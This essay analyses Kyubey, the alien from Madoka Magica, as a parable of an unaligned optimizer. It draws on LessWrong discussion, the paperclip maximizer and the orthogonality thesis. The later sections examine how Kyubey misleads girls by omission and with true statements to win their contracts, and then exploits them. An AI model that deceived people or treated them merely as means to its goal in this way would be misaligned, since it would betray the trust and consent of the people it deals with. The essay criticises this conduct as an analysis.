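# Kyubey's Contracts in Madoka Magica as a Parable of an Alien Utilitarian Optimizer

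## The story and the terms of Kyubey's contract

Kyubey is a small, white, cat-like alien in *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, a 2011 Japanese animated television series. It grants a teenage girl one wish, and in return she becomes a "magical girl" who must fight monsters. The girls learn late that Kyubey's species harvests energy from human emotion, most of all from the moment when a magical girl gives up hope. The species uses that energy to delay the heat death of the universe, when entropy reaches its maximum and no usable energy remains. A few writers interested in the dangers of artificial intelligence have taken the character as a parable of a powerful agent that pursues a vast goal and gives no weight to the people it uses.

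Akiyuki Shinbo directed the twelve-episode series at the studio Shaft, and Gen Urobuchi wrote the script. The first ten episodes aired in Japan between 7 January and 11 March 2011, and the Tōhoku earthquake delayed the last two until 22 April.

On the surface, the series belongs to the magical girl genre, in which an ordinary schoolgirl usually gets a costume, a set of powers and a cute animal companion that explains the rules. In *Sailor Moon*, probably the best-known example outside Japan, the companion is a talking cat named Luna. Kyubey looks like one of these helpers and behaves like one for several episodes, so a viewer who knows the genre has good reason to trust it. Shinbo planned the advertising to look innocent too, including the rounded lettering of the title, so the first audience knew about as little as the girls in the story. The SF Encyclopedia's *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*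 entry calls the offer a Faustian pact and credits the makers with putting motives from hard science fiction behind the genre's usual vague magic.

The plot depends on secrets that any explanation of the contract has to reveal. Readers who plan to watch the series may want to do so before reading on.

### How the contract works

Kyubey approaches a girl who has what it calls potential. Only such girls and existing magical girls can see or hear it, and it talks to them by telepathy. Parents and teachers therefore have no say in her decision. The girl names her wish, Kyubey grants it, and the contract takes effect at once.

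Kyubey first draws the girl's soul out of her body and places it in a jewel, the soul gem, which becomes the source of her magic and the real seat of her life. Her body, which Kyubey likens to hardware, becomes tougher and feels less pain, but it works only while the gem is within about 100 metres. In episode 6, one girl throws another's gem off a motorway bridge to stop a fight, and the owner drops lifeless. She revives when a third girl brings the gem back. If someone breaks the gem, its owner dies for good. Kyubey sees this as a plain improvement for anyone who has to fight, and the argument has some merit on its own terms, since a magical girl can survive wounds that would kill an ordinary person.

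After making the contract, a magical girl must fight witches, monsters that hide in small distorted worlds called labyrinths and drive people to suicide. The public knows nothing about them. When a magical girl dies in a labyrinth, her family and school learn only that she is missing. A witch that dies may leave behind a grief seed, a small object that a magical girl can use to clean her soul gem. The fan-run Puella Magi Wiki describes the grief seed as a witch's egg.

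A magical girl has to keep killing witches because her soul gem darkens when she uses magic or despairs, and the grief seeds that witches leave behind clean it. Each fight also uses up some of the magic she is fighting to restore. The shortage of grief seeds sets the girls against one another. They guard territories, and one of them stops a newcomer from killing a familiar, a witch's minor servant, because only a mature witch yields a grief seed, even though this leaves the familiar free to prey on people in the meantime.

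When a gem goes completely dark, it breaks and turns into a grief seed, from which the girl emerges as a witch. Nobody in the series finds a way to reverse the change. One character dies trying, and Kyubey knew beforehand that she would fail. Kyubey remarks that the Japanese terms fit, because a *shōjo* (girl) is a woman who has not yet grown up, and a *mahō shōjo* (magical girl) will grow into a *majo* (witch).

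The change releases a large burst of energy, and the Incubators collect it. (Incubator is the proper name of Kyubey's species, and "Kyubey" seems to derive from it.) The new witch then preys on people, other magical girls hunt her, and the grief seed she leaves keeps one of them going a little longer. The arrangement largely sustains itself, because former magical girls create the need for new recruits and supply the grief seeds that keep those recruits working. This implies, though Kyubey does not say so, that the Incubators gain less when a girl dies early in combat, because she never goes through the change that releases the energy. The contract never lets a girl stop, so she either dies in combat or becomes a witch.

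### What the energy is for

Kyubey explains its reasons in episode 9, starting by asking Madoka, the heroine, whether she knows what "entropy" means. The Puella Magi Wiki's *Thermodynamics* page treats this lecture as the basis of Kyubey's motivation. The first law of thermodynamics states that nothing can create or destroy energy. The second states that in a closed system entropy, roughly the degree to which energy has spread out into forms that can do no work, does not decrease. Every star and every engine adds to the universe's entropy, and in the end all the energy will still exist but none of it will be able to do work.

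The Incubators get around this with magic. In the story, changes in emotion produce a force that is not bound by the first law of thermodynamics, according to the Puella Magi Wiki's *Magic* page, which is marked as lacking citations. Magic can therefore add energy to the universe, and each addition postpones the universe's end. Accounts of the plot differ on whether the Incubators "prevent" or "delay" that end. "Delay" is the safer word, since they have to keep collecting energy for as long as they want the universe to last.

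The Incubators cannot supply the emotion themselves. Kyubey says that its species has none, and that the occasional Incubator who does feel something counts as abnormal. So they searched the universe for a species with strong feelings and chose humans, in particular adolescent girls, who yield the most energy. The yield depends on how much a girl's emotions change, and it is greatest when she falls from hope into despair. On that account, the girl receives the wish in exchange for the contract, and the wish also gives her the hope she will later lose. A girl who had never hoped for much would presumably yield less energy when she despaired.

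Kyubey says this has gone on throughout human history and that magical girls had a part in many of history's main events. The system does not depend on the one creature the girls meet, because Kyubey's kind share a single mind. When a girl shoots one body, another walks in, eats the corpse and continues the conversation. The newest film, *Walpurgisnacht: Rising*, opened in Japan on 28 August 2026, and its official description of Kyubey still gives the creature's purpose as extending the life of the universe with the energy of girls who become witches. The Puella Magi Wiki reproduces this description on its *Puella Magi Madoka Magica the Movie* page.

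### The five girls and the ending

Madoka Kaname is a kind, rather timid fourteen-year-old who spends nearly the whole series deciding whether to accept Kyubey's contract. Kyubey wants to recruit her more than any other girl because her potential is the greatest it has seen.

Sayaka Miki is Madoka's best friend. She makes a contract to help a boy she loves, takes her duty as a magical girl more seriously than the others do, and becomes a witch in episode 8. Viewers learn most of what they know about the contract from what happens to her.

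Mami Tomoe, an experienced magical girl and an older pupil at the same school, shows the other two what the life is like. She makes it look noble but admits to Madoka that it is lonely and frightening. In episode 3, a witch she seemed to have beaten changes shape and kills her.

Kyoko Sakura comes from a neighbouring city to take over Mami's territory. Her wish led to her family's death, and she has concluded that a magical girl should fight only for herself. She later acts against this belief and dies trying to bring Sayaka back.

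From the start, Homura Akemi, a transfer student, warns Madoka off and tries to kill Kyubey before it can reach her. Episode 10 explains why. In an earlier version of the same month, Homura was a shy girl just out of hospital, and Madoka, already a magical girl, saved her life and then died fighting Walpurgisnacht, a witch strong enough to wreck the city. Homura made a contract that let her go back and try to protect her friend. She has since relived the month many times, and every attempt has failed.

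Homura's time loops also matter to the terms of the contract. A girl's potential depends on how much the course of events depends on her, and each time Homura starts again, she ties another timeline to Madoka. Kyubey works this out in episode 11 and tells Homura. Her efforts to keep Madoka away from the Incubators have made Madoka the most valuable girl they have ever found, and the one who would become the worst witch.

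In the last episode Madoka finally makes a contract, and wishes to erase all witches, past and future, before they are born. The wish rewrites the laws of the universe so that magical girls vanish peacefully when they reach the point of despair. It also removes Madoka from human existence, and almost nobody but Homura remembers her.

### Who has used the story, and when

Some viewers' interpretations of this story rely on two terms from the study of AI. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. An optimizer is an agent or process that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some measure. A chess program is a simple example, since it scores positions and picks the move that leads to the best score it can find. An optimizer's measure doesn't have to take people into account, and much of the worry about alignment is that a strong optimizer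 whose measure leaves people out has no reason to spare them when they are useful or in the way. At first sight, the Incubators fit this description well, because their measure is usable energy and the girls are a means of getting it.

Most of the people who drew the comparison belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. They wrote little about Kyubey, all of it informal and none of it research: remarks in a forum thread, one short post with its comments, and a fan novel more loosely connected to the subject.

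The *February 2012 Media Thread* (2012), where members recommended books and shows to one another, appeared within a year of the broadcast. One commenter praised the series and, to avoid saying more about its content, said only that it had "one of the better attempts at depicting an Unfriendly Optimisation Process" in commercial fiction. "Unfriendly" was the forum's word for a powerful process whose goals leave out what humans value. The commenter didn't argue for the claim. The replies go further, though many are in rot13, a letter-swapping cipher that people use to hide spoilers. One commenter had watched out of fondness for the studio and the genre, and was surprised to find superhuman intelligences and "information-asymmetric negotiation", in which one side knows far more than the other. Commenters also discussed an essay on wishes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, and whether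 Kyubey is the sort of genie that twists what people ask for. By early 2012, then, fans had already discussed Kyubey as an optimizer, a negotiator and a wish-granter, though only in passing.

Ulisse Mini published *Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism*, a two-minute read, on LessWrong on 2 December 2022, more than ten years after the series aired. The first fable presents Kyubey as a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the far future, and who therefore considers the suffering of a few teenagers minor compared with a longer-lived universe. The second admires Homura's determination. The third describes magical girls as mesa-optimizers, systems that come out of a training process as optimizers in their own right and may pursue a different goal from the one they were trained for. It is the most direct use of the series to make a point about alignment, but it is only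 a few lines long. Mini labelled the whole post "whimsical" and wrote much of it tongue in cheek, so it is better evidence that people had thought of the comparison than that anyone had worked it out.

The fan novel is *To the Stars*, by the pseudonymous writer Hieronym. It carries the world of the series into the far future, and a commenter under Mini's post put it at about 850,000 words, still unfinished. Alignment comes up in an interview in the novel, where a prize-winning computer scientist recalls the night he suddenly saw how to make thinking machines reliably friendly. According to a note to the interview, the timing closely matches a wish that an anonymous girl made the same day. Yudkowsky has written on Twitter that the novel's system of government, called Governance, influenced the one he imagined for dath ilan, a fictional world of his own. That influence concerns competent government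 and has little to do with Kyubey. A music video mentioned in the same comments also has little to do with Kyubey. It sets "The Circle", a song from the effective altruism movement about widening the circle of moral concern, to footage from the series.

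## Whether Kyubey is an indifferent optimizer or a utilitarian

Fans have described Kyubey in two conflicting ways. The LessWrong commenter of 2012 said the series depicted an "Unfriendly Optimisation Process". Mini's fable instead presents Kyubey as a moral reasoner, and a caption in *Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism* calls it "what peak utilitarianism looks like". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian can do terrible things to a girl, but only after counting her suffering as a loss, which an indifferent optimizer never does.

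Malice, indifference and impartial concern can all lead to the same act, so it helps to ask what the agent would give up to hurt or spare its victim. A malicious agent would give something up to hurt her. An indifferent one would give up nothing to do either, because her interests don't matter to it for their own sake. An agent with impartial concern would give something up to spare her, as long as others didn't lose more than she gained. For Kyubey, the test is whether the Incubators would ever accept less energy so that a girl suffered less.

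### Lovecraft's creatures and the paperclip maximizer

Malice is the easiest of the three to rule out. At Sakura-Con, a Seattle anime convention, a fan asked Urobuchi whether Kyubey was evil. Urobuchi compared Kyubey to the creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which take no interest in humans, and added, "He isn't evil, it is his lack of feelings that makes him scary" (Loveridge 2012, *Gen Urobuchi, Katsushi Ota and Atsuhiro Iwakami Q&A*). Emiri Katō, who voiced Kyubey, seems to have seen the character similarly, saying in an interview that it never thinks of itself as bad (Takahashi 2011, *NewType 2011-07*).

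Urobuchi also wanted the audience to notice how far Kyubey's morals are from the girls'. One way he showed this was the scene where Kyubey eats its own corpse. Human viewers find this revolting, but for an Incubator it recovers energy that would otherwise be wasted.

Three years before the series aired, Yudkowsky (2008) described an artificial mind with a similar attitude in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," and added that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong's reference entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, explains that such a machine could destroy humanity without malice by using up resources that people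 need to live. In a later version of his remark that Caplan (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost in paperclips.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve almost any end. A very intelligent agent could therefore devote itself to making paperclips without seeing that as pointless. The thesis can hold even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, because an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Kyubey is a fair illustration, since it plans well and finds human values baffling.

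Bostrom also warns that an AI could be much less like us than a space alien. Evolution would probably give an alien some concern for food, injury, offspring or its standing in the group, and an AI need not have any of these concerns. Kyubey is nominally an alien but often behaves more like the AI. Its attitude to being shot largely fits Bostrom's point that agents that can easily switch bodies have little reason to protect any particular one, provided that something survives to pursue the goal.

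Kyubey's goal of keeping the universe alive is less like making paperclips than like curing cancer, though. According to the LessWrong entry, paperclips suit the thought experiment partly because they carry so little emotional weight, unlike a cure for cancer, but an optimizer whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could still succeed by vaporizing everybody. A kind person might also want to keep the universe alive, so it is easy to mistake Kyubey's pursuit of that goal for kindness.

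Some viewers doubted that Kyubey lacks emotion. One commenter in the *February 2012 Media Thread* praised how non-human and creepy Kyubey was but found some of the "we don't do this emotion thing" material unconvincing. The commenter still preferred this portrayal to the basically human aliens of most popular fiction. The Mary Sue's *Psychopathy, Feminism, and Narrative Agency in Madoka Magica* notes that the Incubators treat feelings as an illness yet seek out girls in emotional turmoil. Kyubey has to predict feelings well, but it can do that without having them, just as a doctor can predict when a patient's pain will start without sharing it.

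If Kyubey really feels nothing, it isn't cruel, but Urobuchi's remark doesn't settle whether it is indifferent or utilitarian. That depends on how it weighs other people's lives. A being without emotions could still count everyone's welfare because it had concluded that it should.

### Why the Incubators keep people alive

Kyubey needs people alive, capable of hope, and living in a society that raises more of them, whereas a paperclip maximizer can use them as raw material or clear them away to make room. In episode 9, Kyubey reasons about humans as a farmer does about livestock, telling Madoka that they are numerous and breed quickly, and that one person's emotions yield more energy than it takes to produce and raise that person. A commenter in the 2012 thread concluded that because human society is a valuable energy source, the Incubators would want to keep any disruption within limits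 they can control.

The story therefore fits exploitation better than extinction. Anime Feminist's *Kyubey's Multi-Level Marketing Scheme* compares Kyubey to a boss whose workers fight one another for resources and never have the time or energy to turn on him. Such a boss harms his workers badly, but he needs them to keep working.

The protection lasts only as long as people are useful, however. In one of the timelines in episode 10, Madoka becomes a witch powerful enough to destroy the Earth. Kyubey has met its energy quota by then and doesn't mind. Puella Magi Wiki's *Community:Philosophical Observations* (2011), a long fan essay, compares this to slash-and-burn farming. It brings Kyubey closer to the paperclip maximizer again, because it suggests that the Incubators valued living humans only for what they produced. (The word "quota" is awkward for anyone who sees Kyubey as a pure maximizer,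 since a maximizer never has enough. Perhaps the quota covers only Earth.)

### Kyubey's argument, premise by premise

None of this yet rules out the utilitarian reading. A utilitarian might also sacrifice a planet if enough depended on it. Mini called the fable "Kyubey Shuts Up And Multiplies", after a LessWrong slogan that tells people to do the arithmetic even when their feelings object, and the fable itself is mostly a cheerful instruction to "do the math". Set out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

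1. The universe is running out of usable energy, and life will end when none remains.
2. The despair of magical girls supplies energy that escapes this limit.
3. The good of a longer-lived universe outweighs the girls' suffering.
4. If the good an act does outweighs the harm, the act is permissible.

It follows that the Incubators may go on harvesting.

Kyubey states the physics badly. It tells Madoka that the heat from burning wood doesn't match the labour of growing the tree, that energy shrinks whenever it changes form, and that the universe is therefore running out of it. The last claim contradicts conservation of energy, since only the usable share declines. Saying "usable energy" would fix this premise, but there is no similar fix for the next one, that despair can supply new energy. That energy would have to come from nowhere, which conservation forbids, so the argument fails for the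 real universe. The story stipulates that magic is exempt, so it makes sense to grant the premise and see what follows. Even then, each harvest only delays the point at which usable energy runs out.

The series never says how many years one girl's despair adds to the universe, so nobody can calculate how much time the contracts add in total. On the Puella Magi Wiki's thermodynamics page, one fan tried to estimate how much energy the girls would have to supply. The estimate assumes that the Incubators want to keep the universe's energy density constant as it expands, that one person in a thousand is a magical girl, and that each girl defeats a witch every two days. Every grief seed would then have to supply about 3.3 × 10⁵² joules, enough to create roughly 184,000 stars the size of the Sun. There is a reasonable objection in another note on the page: Kyubey never claims to be maintaining the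 energy density, and a much smaller yield would still count as resisting entropy, though it might not make a noticeable difference.

Kyubey's hurry is harder to explain because heat death is so far away. The dimmest stars should go on shining for trillions of years, which seems to leave plenty of time to look for an energy source that doesn't depend on teenagers. Distance alone doesn't defeat the argument, since a utilitarian who counts everyone equally can't dismiss future people because they are far off. Kyubey also has a partial reply. It asks Madoka whether she knows how many civilizations there are and how much energy they use at every moment. If that energy is gone for good, more of it is lost during any delay.

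Whether this loss matters morally depends on who lives in those civilizations. According to a footnote to the fable, humans appear to be the only species with feelings, in which case the Incubators may be saving a universe full of beings who can't enjoy it. The same dispute arose in the comments on Wrong Every Time's *Gen Urobuchi and the Human Spirit* (2013), which describes the bargain as one girl for a hundred billion life forms, again and again. A utilitarian commenter objected that, in utilitarian terms, sacrificing a being that can feel happiness for beings that can't is the same as killing it for no reason. The blogger replied that the Incubators clearly value their own existence, which could serve as their equivalent of happiness, and that future humans will benefit too. Another commenter rejected any substitute for happiness, arguing that utilitarianism gives beings moral weight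 because they are sentient.

The appeal to future humans is the stronger part of that reply. Kyubey uses it too, telling Madoka that humans will one day leave their planet and won't want to inherit an exhausted universe. But it fits badly with episode 10, where Kyubey abandons the Earth once the quota is full. If humans are the only creatures whose lives can go well or badly, a utilitarian should protect the Earth above everything else. The utilitarian reading could still hold if other species have feelings, which the series allows for, because Kyubey says only that its own species has no emotions.

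A commenter in the 2012 thread, writing in rot13, said the real horror lay in the laws of the story's universe, which "allowed entropy reversal, but ensured that hope and despair balanced to zero". If that is right, the extra time gained by reversing entropy may bring humans no net benefit, because every added hope comes with an equal despair. An Incubator counting energy would still consider the contracts a gain, but a utilitarian counting welfare would not.

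*試析《魔法少女小圓》中的邊沁效益主義*, an essay on the website of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, argues that Kyubey is a utilitarian in the style of Jeremy Bentham. Bentham proposed adding up pleasures and pains according to factors such as their intensity, duration and certainty, and the number of people they affect. The essay weighs the girls and the witches' victims against everyone else in the universe, and concludes that the total is far in Kyubey's favour. However, it also says that Kyubey chose witches because they are the most efficient source of energy, which doesn't mean that no other source exists.

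This is a bigger problem for Kyubey than the essay suggests. The last premise permits any act that does more good than harm, but utilitarianism as defined above requires the *best* available act. If the Incubators could get most of the energy with much less misery, a utilitarian would tell them to stop. The yield depends on how much a girl's emotions change, so in principle a rise from despair to hope might produce energy too. Kyubey could answer that its species has searched the universe and found nothing better, but by "most efficient" it means producing the most energy, and it doesn't mention suffering.

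A follower of Immanuel Kant would object to the contracts even if their benefits outweighed their harm, because Kantian ethics holds that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Madoka raises a similar objection when she asks whether the girls are consumables. Kyubey answers by citing the energy needs of other civilizations. A little later it remarks that there are 6.9 billion humans, with ten more every four seconds, and asks why the death of a single one should cause such a fuss.

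A utilitarian can put Kyubey's case more sympathetically. If nobody uses the girls, other people will die sooner, and it isn't obvious why those people should count for less than the girls. The Tsing Hua essay compares the situation to the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and towards one. In a later version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and the essay argues that recruiting Madoka is more like the push. Many people who would steer the trolley refuse to push the man, and a Kantian can explain that pushing him uses him as a tool, while steering doesn't use the person on the side track. Kyubey uses the girls as tools too, because the energy comes from their despair. A committed utilitarian would push the man anyway, so this objection is a reason to reject Kyubey's morality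 but doesn't settle whether that morality is utilitarian.

### A choice between two harvests

The two readings predict different choices when a less harmful source of energy is available. The numbers here are invented, on the assumption that each unit of energy supports one unit of welfare somewhere in the universe.

| Option | Energy collected | Welfare it supports | Suffering it causes | Net welfare |
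|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harvest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentler system | 80 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Witch system | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

An energy maximizer picks the witch system because it yields 100 units of energy rather than 80, while a welfare maximizer picks the gentler system because it yields 75 units of welfare rather than 50. Both prefer the witch system to no harvest at all. Kyubey's argument compares the witch system only with a dying universe, so it doesn't show which kind of maximizer Kyubey is.

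*The Rebellion Story*, the 2013 film sequel, comes close to offering the Incubators this choice. Madoka's wish has abolished witches, and magical girls now fight other monsters, which supply the Incubators with less energy. At the end of the series, Homura tells Kyubey about the old system, and Kyubey calls witches an attractive way to collect emotional energy. In the film, the Incubators act on this interest. They seal Homura off from the Law of Cycles, the force that Madoka has become, using an interference-blocking field mentioned in the film's official guidebook (on the Puella Magi Wiki). They plan to draw Madoka back into the physical world and restore the witch system.

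Homura seizes Madoka's power and forces the Incubators to take on the curses of the new world. Kyubey last appears dishevelled and shivering, which gives some support to viewers who doubted that it was incapable of feeling.

The Incubators had a working system that spared girls the worst part of the old one, but they tried to undo it because it yielded less energy. That looks like the choice of an energy maximizer. Katō told Takahashi that Kyubey hadn't changed in the new world at the end of the series, and joined forces with Homura only for efficiency.

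A welfare maximizer could make the same choice if it valued energy highly enough, so this isn't proof. If each unit of energy in the table supported three units of welfare, the gentler system would score 235 and the witch system 250. A utilitarian would prefer the witch system at any value above 2.25. The Incubators might also be sincere utilitarians who miscalculate, since a species that has never felt despair could easily count it as 5 when the true figure is 50.

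Better evidence of utilitarianism would be a case in which an Incubator gave up energy purely to spare someone. Neither the series nor *Rebellion* contains a clear one. Kyubey is therefore more likely to be indifferent, though a utilitarian who valued energy highly enough would have acted in much the same way.

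## What Kyubey leaves out, and whether the girls consent

The Incubators collect the energy under an agreement that each girl has accepted, and Kyubey treats her acceptance as permission. Critics have mostly disagreed. The Avocado's *The Madoka Project* (2022) grants that the girls nominally consent but says this is "certainly not informed consent". Mark Watches (2012), a blog that reviewed the series episode by episode, reads episode 9 partly as a commentary on consent and praises the writers for letting the girls be furious.

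### Lies, omissions and misleading truths

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to be believed. A person can also deceive without lying. In *The Intent to Deceive*, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) count as deception some cases where someone merely lets another person acquire or keep a false belief. This is misleading by omission, which means causing a false belief by withholding a relevant fact without stating anything false. The fact has to be relevant because nobody can mention everything. For example, a house seller misleads a buyer by keeping quiet about sinking foundations, but not by keeping quiet about the neighbour's curtains.

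Paltering means misleading people with true statements. In the traditional example, Saint Athanasius is rowing away from persecutors who don't recognise him. They ask where Athanasius is, he replies that he is not far away, and they hurry on. Paltering is usually better evidence of intent to deceive than silence, because the speaker has to find true words that the listener will misunderstand.

### What the girls learn, and when

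| Episode | What the girls learn | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A girl gets a wish and must then fight witches, which may kill her | Kyubey wants to recruit Madoka and Sayaka |
| 6 | Her soul is in the gem, and her body works only near it | Madoka throws Sayaka's gem off a bridge |
| 8–9 | Magical girls turn into witches | Sayaka changes in front of Kyoko, and Homura tells Madoka |
| 9 | The Incubators harvest energy from that change | Kyubey visits Madoka after she has heard about Sayaka |
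| 11 | The Incubators have influenced human history from early on | Kyubey visits Madoka after Sayaka's funeral |

The offer is fairly candid about the danger. According to Fandom's *Episode 02*, Mami warns Madoka and Sayaka that the decision is hard and that a magical girl may die, and she takes them on a witch hunt to show them the work. Sayaka makes her contract in episode 4, after watching a witch kill Mami, so she knows that she could die too.

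But Mami doesn't know the rest. The Mary Sue calls her an unknowing emissary of the Incubators, which seems right. She believes the incomplete account she passes on, and the younger girls trust it because they trust her. Kyubey hardly needs to say anything false. TV Tropes, a fan-run catalogue of storytelling devices, points out that Kyubey tells the girls witches are born from curses but never says where the curses come from.

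In episode 7, Sayaka demands to know why Kyubey didn't tell her about her soul. In Wrong Every Time's account, Kyubey answers "you never asked" and adds that the truth wouldn't have bothered her if she had never found out. Kyubey gives Mami as an example of a girl who never did.

This defence is weaker because Kyubey knew that the fact mattered. One episode earlier, as Wrong Every Time quotes it, Kyubey complains, "You always react like this when you're told what's going on." It has had this conversation before, so it could expect a girl to care where her soul was. It may still not see why she cares. TV Tropes' *Puella Magi Madoka Magica Episode 09 "I'd Never Allow That To Happen"* says that Kyubey honestly can't comprehend why withholding information would count as lying by omission. But Kyubey could still mislead the girls on purpose, because someone who finds an objection baffling can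 learn when people will raise it and avoid the subject until they have signed.

In episode 9, Kyoko does ask Kyubey whether a witch can be turned back into a magical girl. TV Tropes reports that Kyubey says nobody has done it before, in a way that makes it sound possible. Lost in Anime's *Mahou Shoujo Madoka Magica* instead reports that Kyubey says it doesn't know. After Kyoko dies trying, Kyubey tells Homura that there was never any chance.

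Kyubey lied if it said it didn't know whether a rescue was possible. If it said that there was no precedent and that it knew of no method, both statements were true and Kyoko drew the hopeful conclusion herself. The second version fits both accounts, so it seems more likely that Kyubey misled Kyoko with true statements. It also had a motive, because Kyoko's death left Homura to face Walpurgisnacht alone and gave Madoka a strong reason to make a contract.

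### Testing the contract against informed consent

Medical ethics has a developed account of consent when one side knows far more than the other. A patient gives informed consent if the doctor discloses the relevant facts, the patient understands them, nobody forces or manipulates the decision, and the patient is competent to decide.

The contract fails on disclosure for every girl in the main cast except Madoka. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a girl values her wish at 100 units and counts an early death as a loss of 1,000. From what Mami says, she puts the chance of an early death at 5%:

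100 − (0.05 × 1,000) = 50

She accepts, because she expects to gain. Now put in the true risk. Since no magical girl can retire, set the chance that she dies fighting or becomes a witch at 95%, and count becoming a witch as no worse than dying:

100 − (0.95 × 1,000) = −850

She refuses. With these values she would refuse at any risk above 10%, so Kyubey can let her learn that the work is dangerous as long as she doesn't find out how dangerous. Mami's warning is honest, but it may help Kyubey, since a girl who has heard about one serious risk is less likely to suspect a worse one.

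The second condition, understanding, is relevant to the "information-asymmetric negotiation" that one commenter in the *February 2012 Media Thread* saw in the series. Another was irritated that the girls ask so few background questions, and thought somebody should have asked Kyubey almost at once who it was. The complaint is reasonable up to a point, since a girl who asked what eventually happens to magical girls might have learned a lot, or at least noticed an evasive answer.

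But a girl can't ask whether a jewel might contain her soul if she has no reason to imagine it, and Kyubey has a much better idea than she does of which questions are worth asking. The commenter who complained had read about the plot beforehand and allowed for hindsight bias. A reply in the *February 2012 Media Thread* suggested that the girls on screen don't question the Incubators because the Incubators wouldn't offer a wish to a girl who did. Someone else doubted that Kyubey could have chosen so carefully over thousands of years, but even an imperfect preference for trusting girls would make awkward questions rarer. "You never asked" would then be a poor excuse, because Kyubey would have favored girls who were unlikely to ask.

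Telling the girls the truth isn't always enough. In one of the earlier timelines shown in episode 10, Homura warns the others that Kyubey is deceiving them, but they don't believe her until Sayaka becomes a witch. By the later timeline of episode 7, Homura has stopped expecting anyone to listen.

#### Mami's wish after the crash

Mami made her wish after a traffic accident, and she tells the younger girls that she had no time to think about it. The Mary Sue describes Kyubey as cornering her. But nothing in the series suggests that Kyubey caused the crash, so the offer wasn't a threat, and without it she would have died. A doctor may treat a dying patient who can't consent, on the assumption that the patient would want to live.

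But a doctor doesn't demand a lifetime of combat in return. The law of rescue at sea offers a closer comparison. In a 1903 English case, a tug master told a ship in danger that the price was "£1,000 or no rope". The court set the bargain aside and awarded him £200. It accepted that a rescuer deserves payment, but not any amount a desperate person will agree to.

Mami might have accepted even if she had known all the facts. In the invented numbers, she loses 1,000 for certain if she refuses. If she accepts, she gains a wish worth 100 and loses 1,000 later, for a total of −900. But if she thinks becoming a witch is worse than dying, counts it as a loss of 1,200, and is sure it will happen, accepting comes to −1,100 and she should refuse.

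Episode 10 suggests that Mami might see it that way. In the timeline where Sayaka becomes a witch and reveals the truth, Mami kills Kyoko and turns her gun on Homura so that neither can become one. She is in shock, so this may not be her settled view, but her reaction still makes her a bad example of a girl who was better off not knowing. When Kyubey called her ignorance harmless in episode 7, the subject was where her soul was kept, but Kyubey had also not told her that magical girls become witches.

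#### Deciding at fourteen

Madoka is fourteen. In most countries a doctor would want a parent's agreement before giving someone that age serious treatment, although some legal systems make exceptions for minors who understand the treatment well. Kyubey approaches girls whose parents can't see or hear it. Wrong Every Time describes Kyubey as a nearly omniscient being that tricks adolescents, who are bound to make mistakes. In the same episode, Madoka's mother advises her to learn to make mistakes while she is young. That advice is good for mistakes a person can recover from, but no girl can withdraw from the contract.

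Being young doesn't make a girl's judgment worthless. Madoka puts off the decision for nearly the whole series, which is more caution than many adults show. By the end she knows about the soul gems, the witches and the harvest. The Avocado says she can finally make the informed decision that most magical girls never get to make. Her mother stops her at the shelter and wonders whether someone has tricked her, then lets her go without knowing what she has decided.

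Even this consent has weak points. Madoka decides while her friend is losing a fight, and Kyubey helped bring about that emergency by letting Kyoko die. Kyubey also sends Madoka towards the fight. Puella Magi Wiki's *Madoka Magica Episode 11* says that it avoids a clear answer about whether Homura can win and urges Madoka to go and see, while The Avocado says it tells her that Homura stands no chance. Still, Madoka understands the contract well enough to use it against Kyubey, and her choice is the closest the series comes to real consent.

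### Kyubey's defence of the bargain

Kyubey can defend itself with more than "you never asked", because it does seek the girls' agreement and accepts a refusal, at least for a while. When Madoka is too frightened to make a contract in episode 4, it leaves her alone. After explaining the harvest in episode 9, it asks her only to let it know if she ever feels like dying for the universe, as Wrong Every Time quotes it. A species that saw humans purely as material might not bother to ask. But Sayaka agreed only to fight witches, and nobody asked if she was also willing to become one, so her consent didn't cover it.

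Kyubey also answers most direct questions, sometimes at length. When Sayaka confronts it about her soul, it explains the advantages of the arrangement and touches her gem so that she feels the pain the arrangement has been sparing her. This openness counts in Kyubey's favour, since many human swindlers would have kept up the pretence. But it comes after the contract, when the girl can no longer use the answer to refuse, and Kyoko's case shows that Kyubey's answers can also mislead.

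Kyubey's offer also leaves out the universe's need for energy. Lost in Anime asks where the talk of noble sacrifice was when the girls were signing up. The purpose might have appealed to a girl as generous as Madoka, so if Kyubey believed the case was as strong as it later claims, it gave up a good argument by keeping quiet. Perhaps it expected most girls to say no.

In episode 11 Kyubey shows Madoka that Cleopatra, Himiko (a queen in ancient Japan) and Joan of Arc were magical girls, and claims that without the Incubators humans would still be living naked in caves. In the world of the story this could be true, though Madoka has no means of checking it. If it is, everyone alive owes something to those girls, but it doesn't follow that the girls consented to their suffering, and most of the benefit went to other people. A note on the Puella Magi Wiki suggests that Kyubey is also warning Madoka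 that wishing the Incubators had never come to Earth could undo centuries of progress. Kyubey would then be using the speech to bargain with her as well as to defend the Incubators.

Kyubey then compares humans with livestock. In the English version of the speech on TV Tropes' *People Farms*, it says that farm animals get food, protection and the chance to reproduce, and survive at higher rates than they would in the wild. Kyubey calls this "mutually beneficial for both parties" and adds that the Incubators are "much more accommodating" than humans are to their animals. Wrong Every Time agrees that they are, but objects that the comparison works only for someone who sees nothing especially valuable in human sentience.

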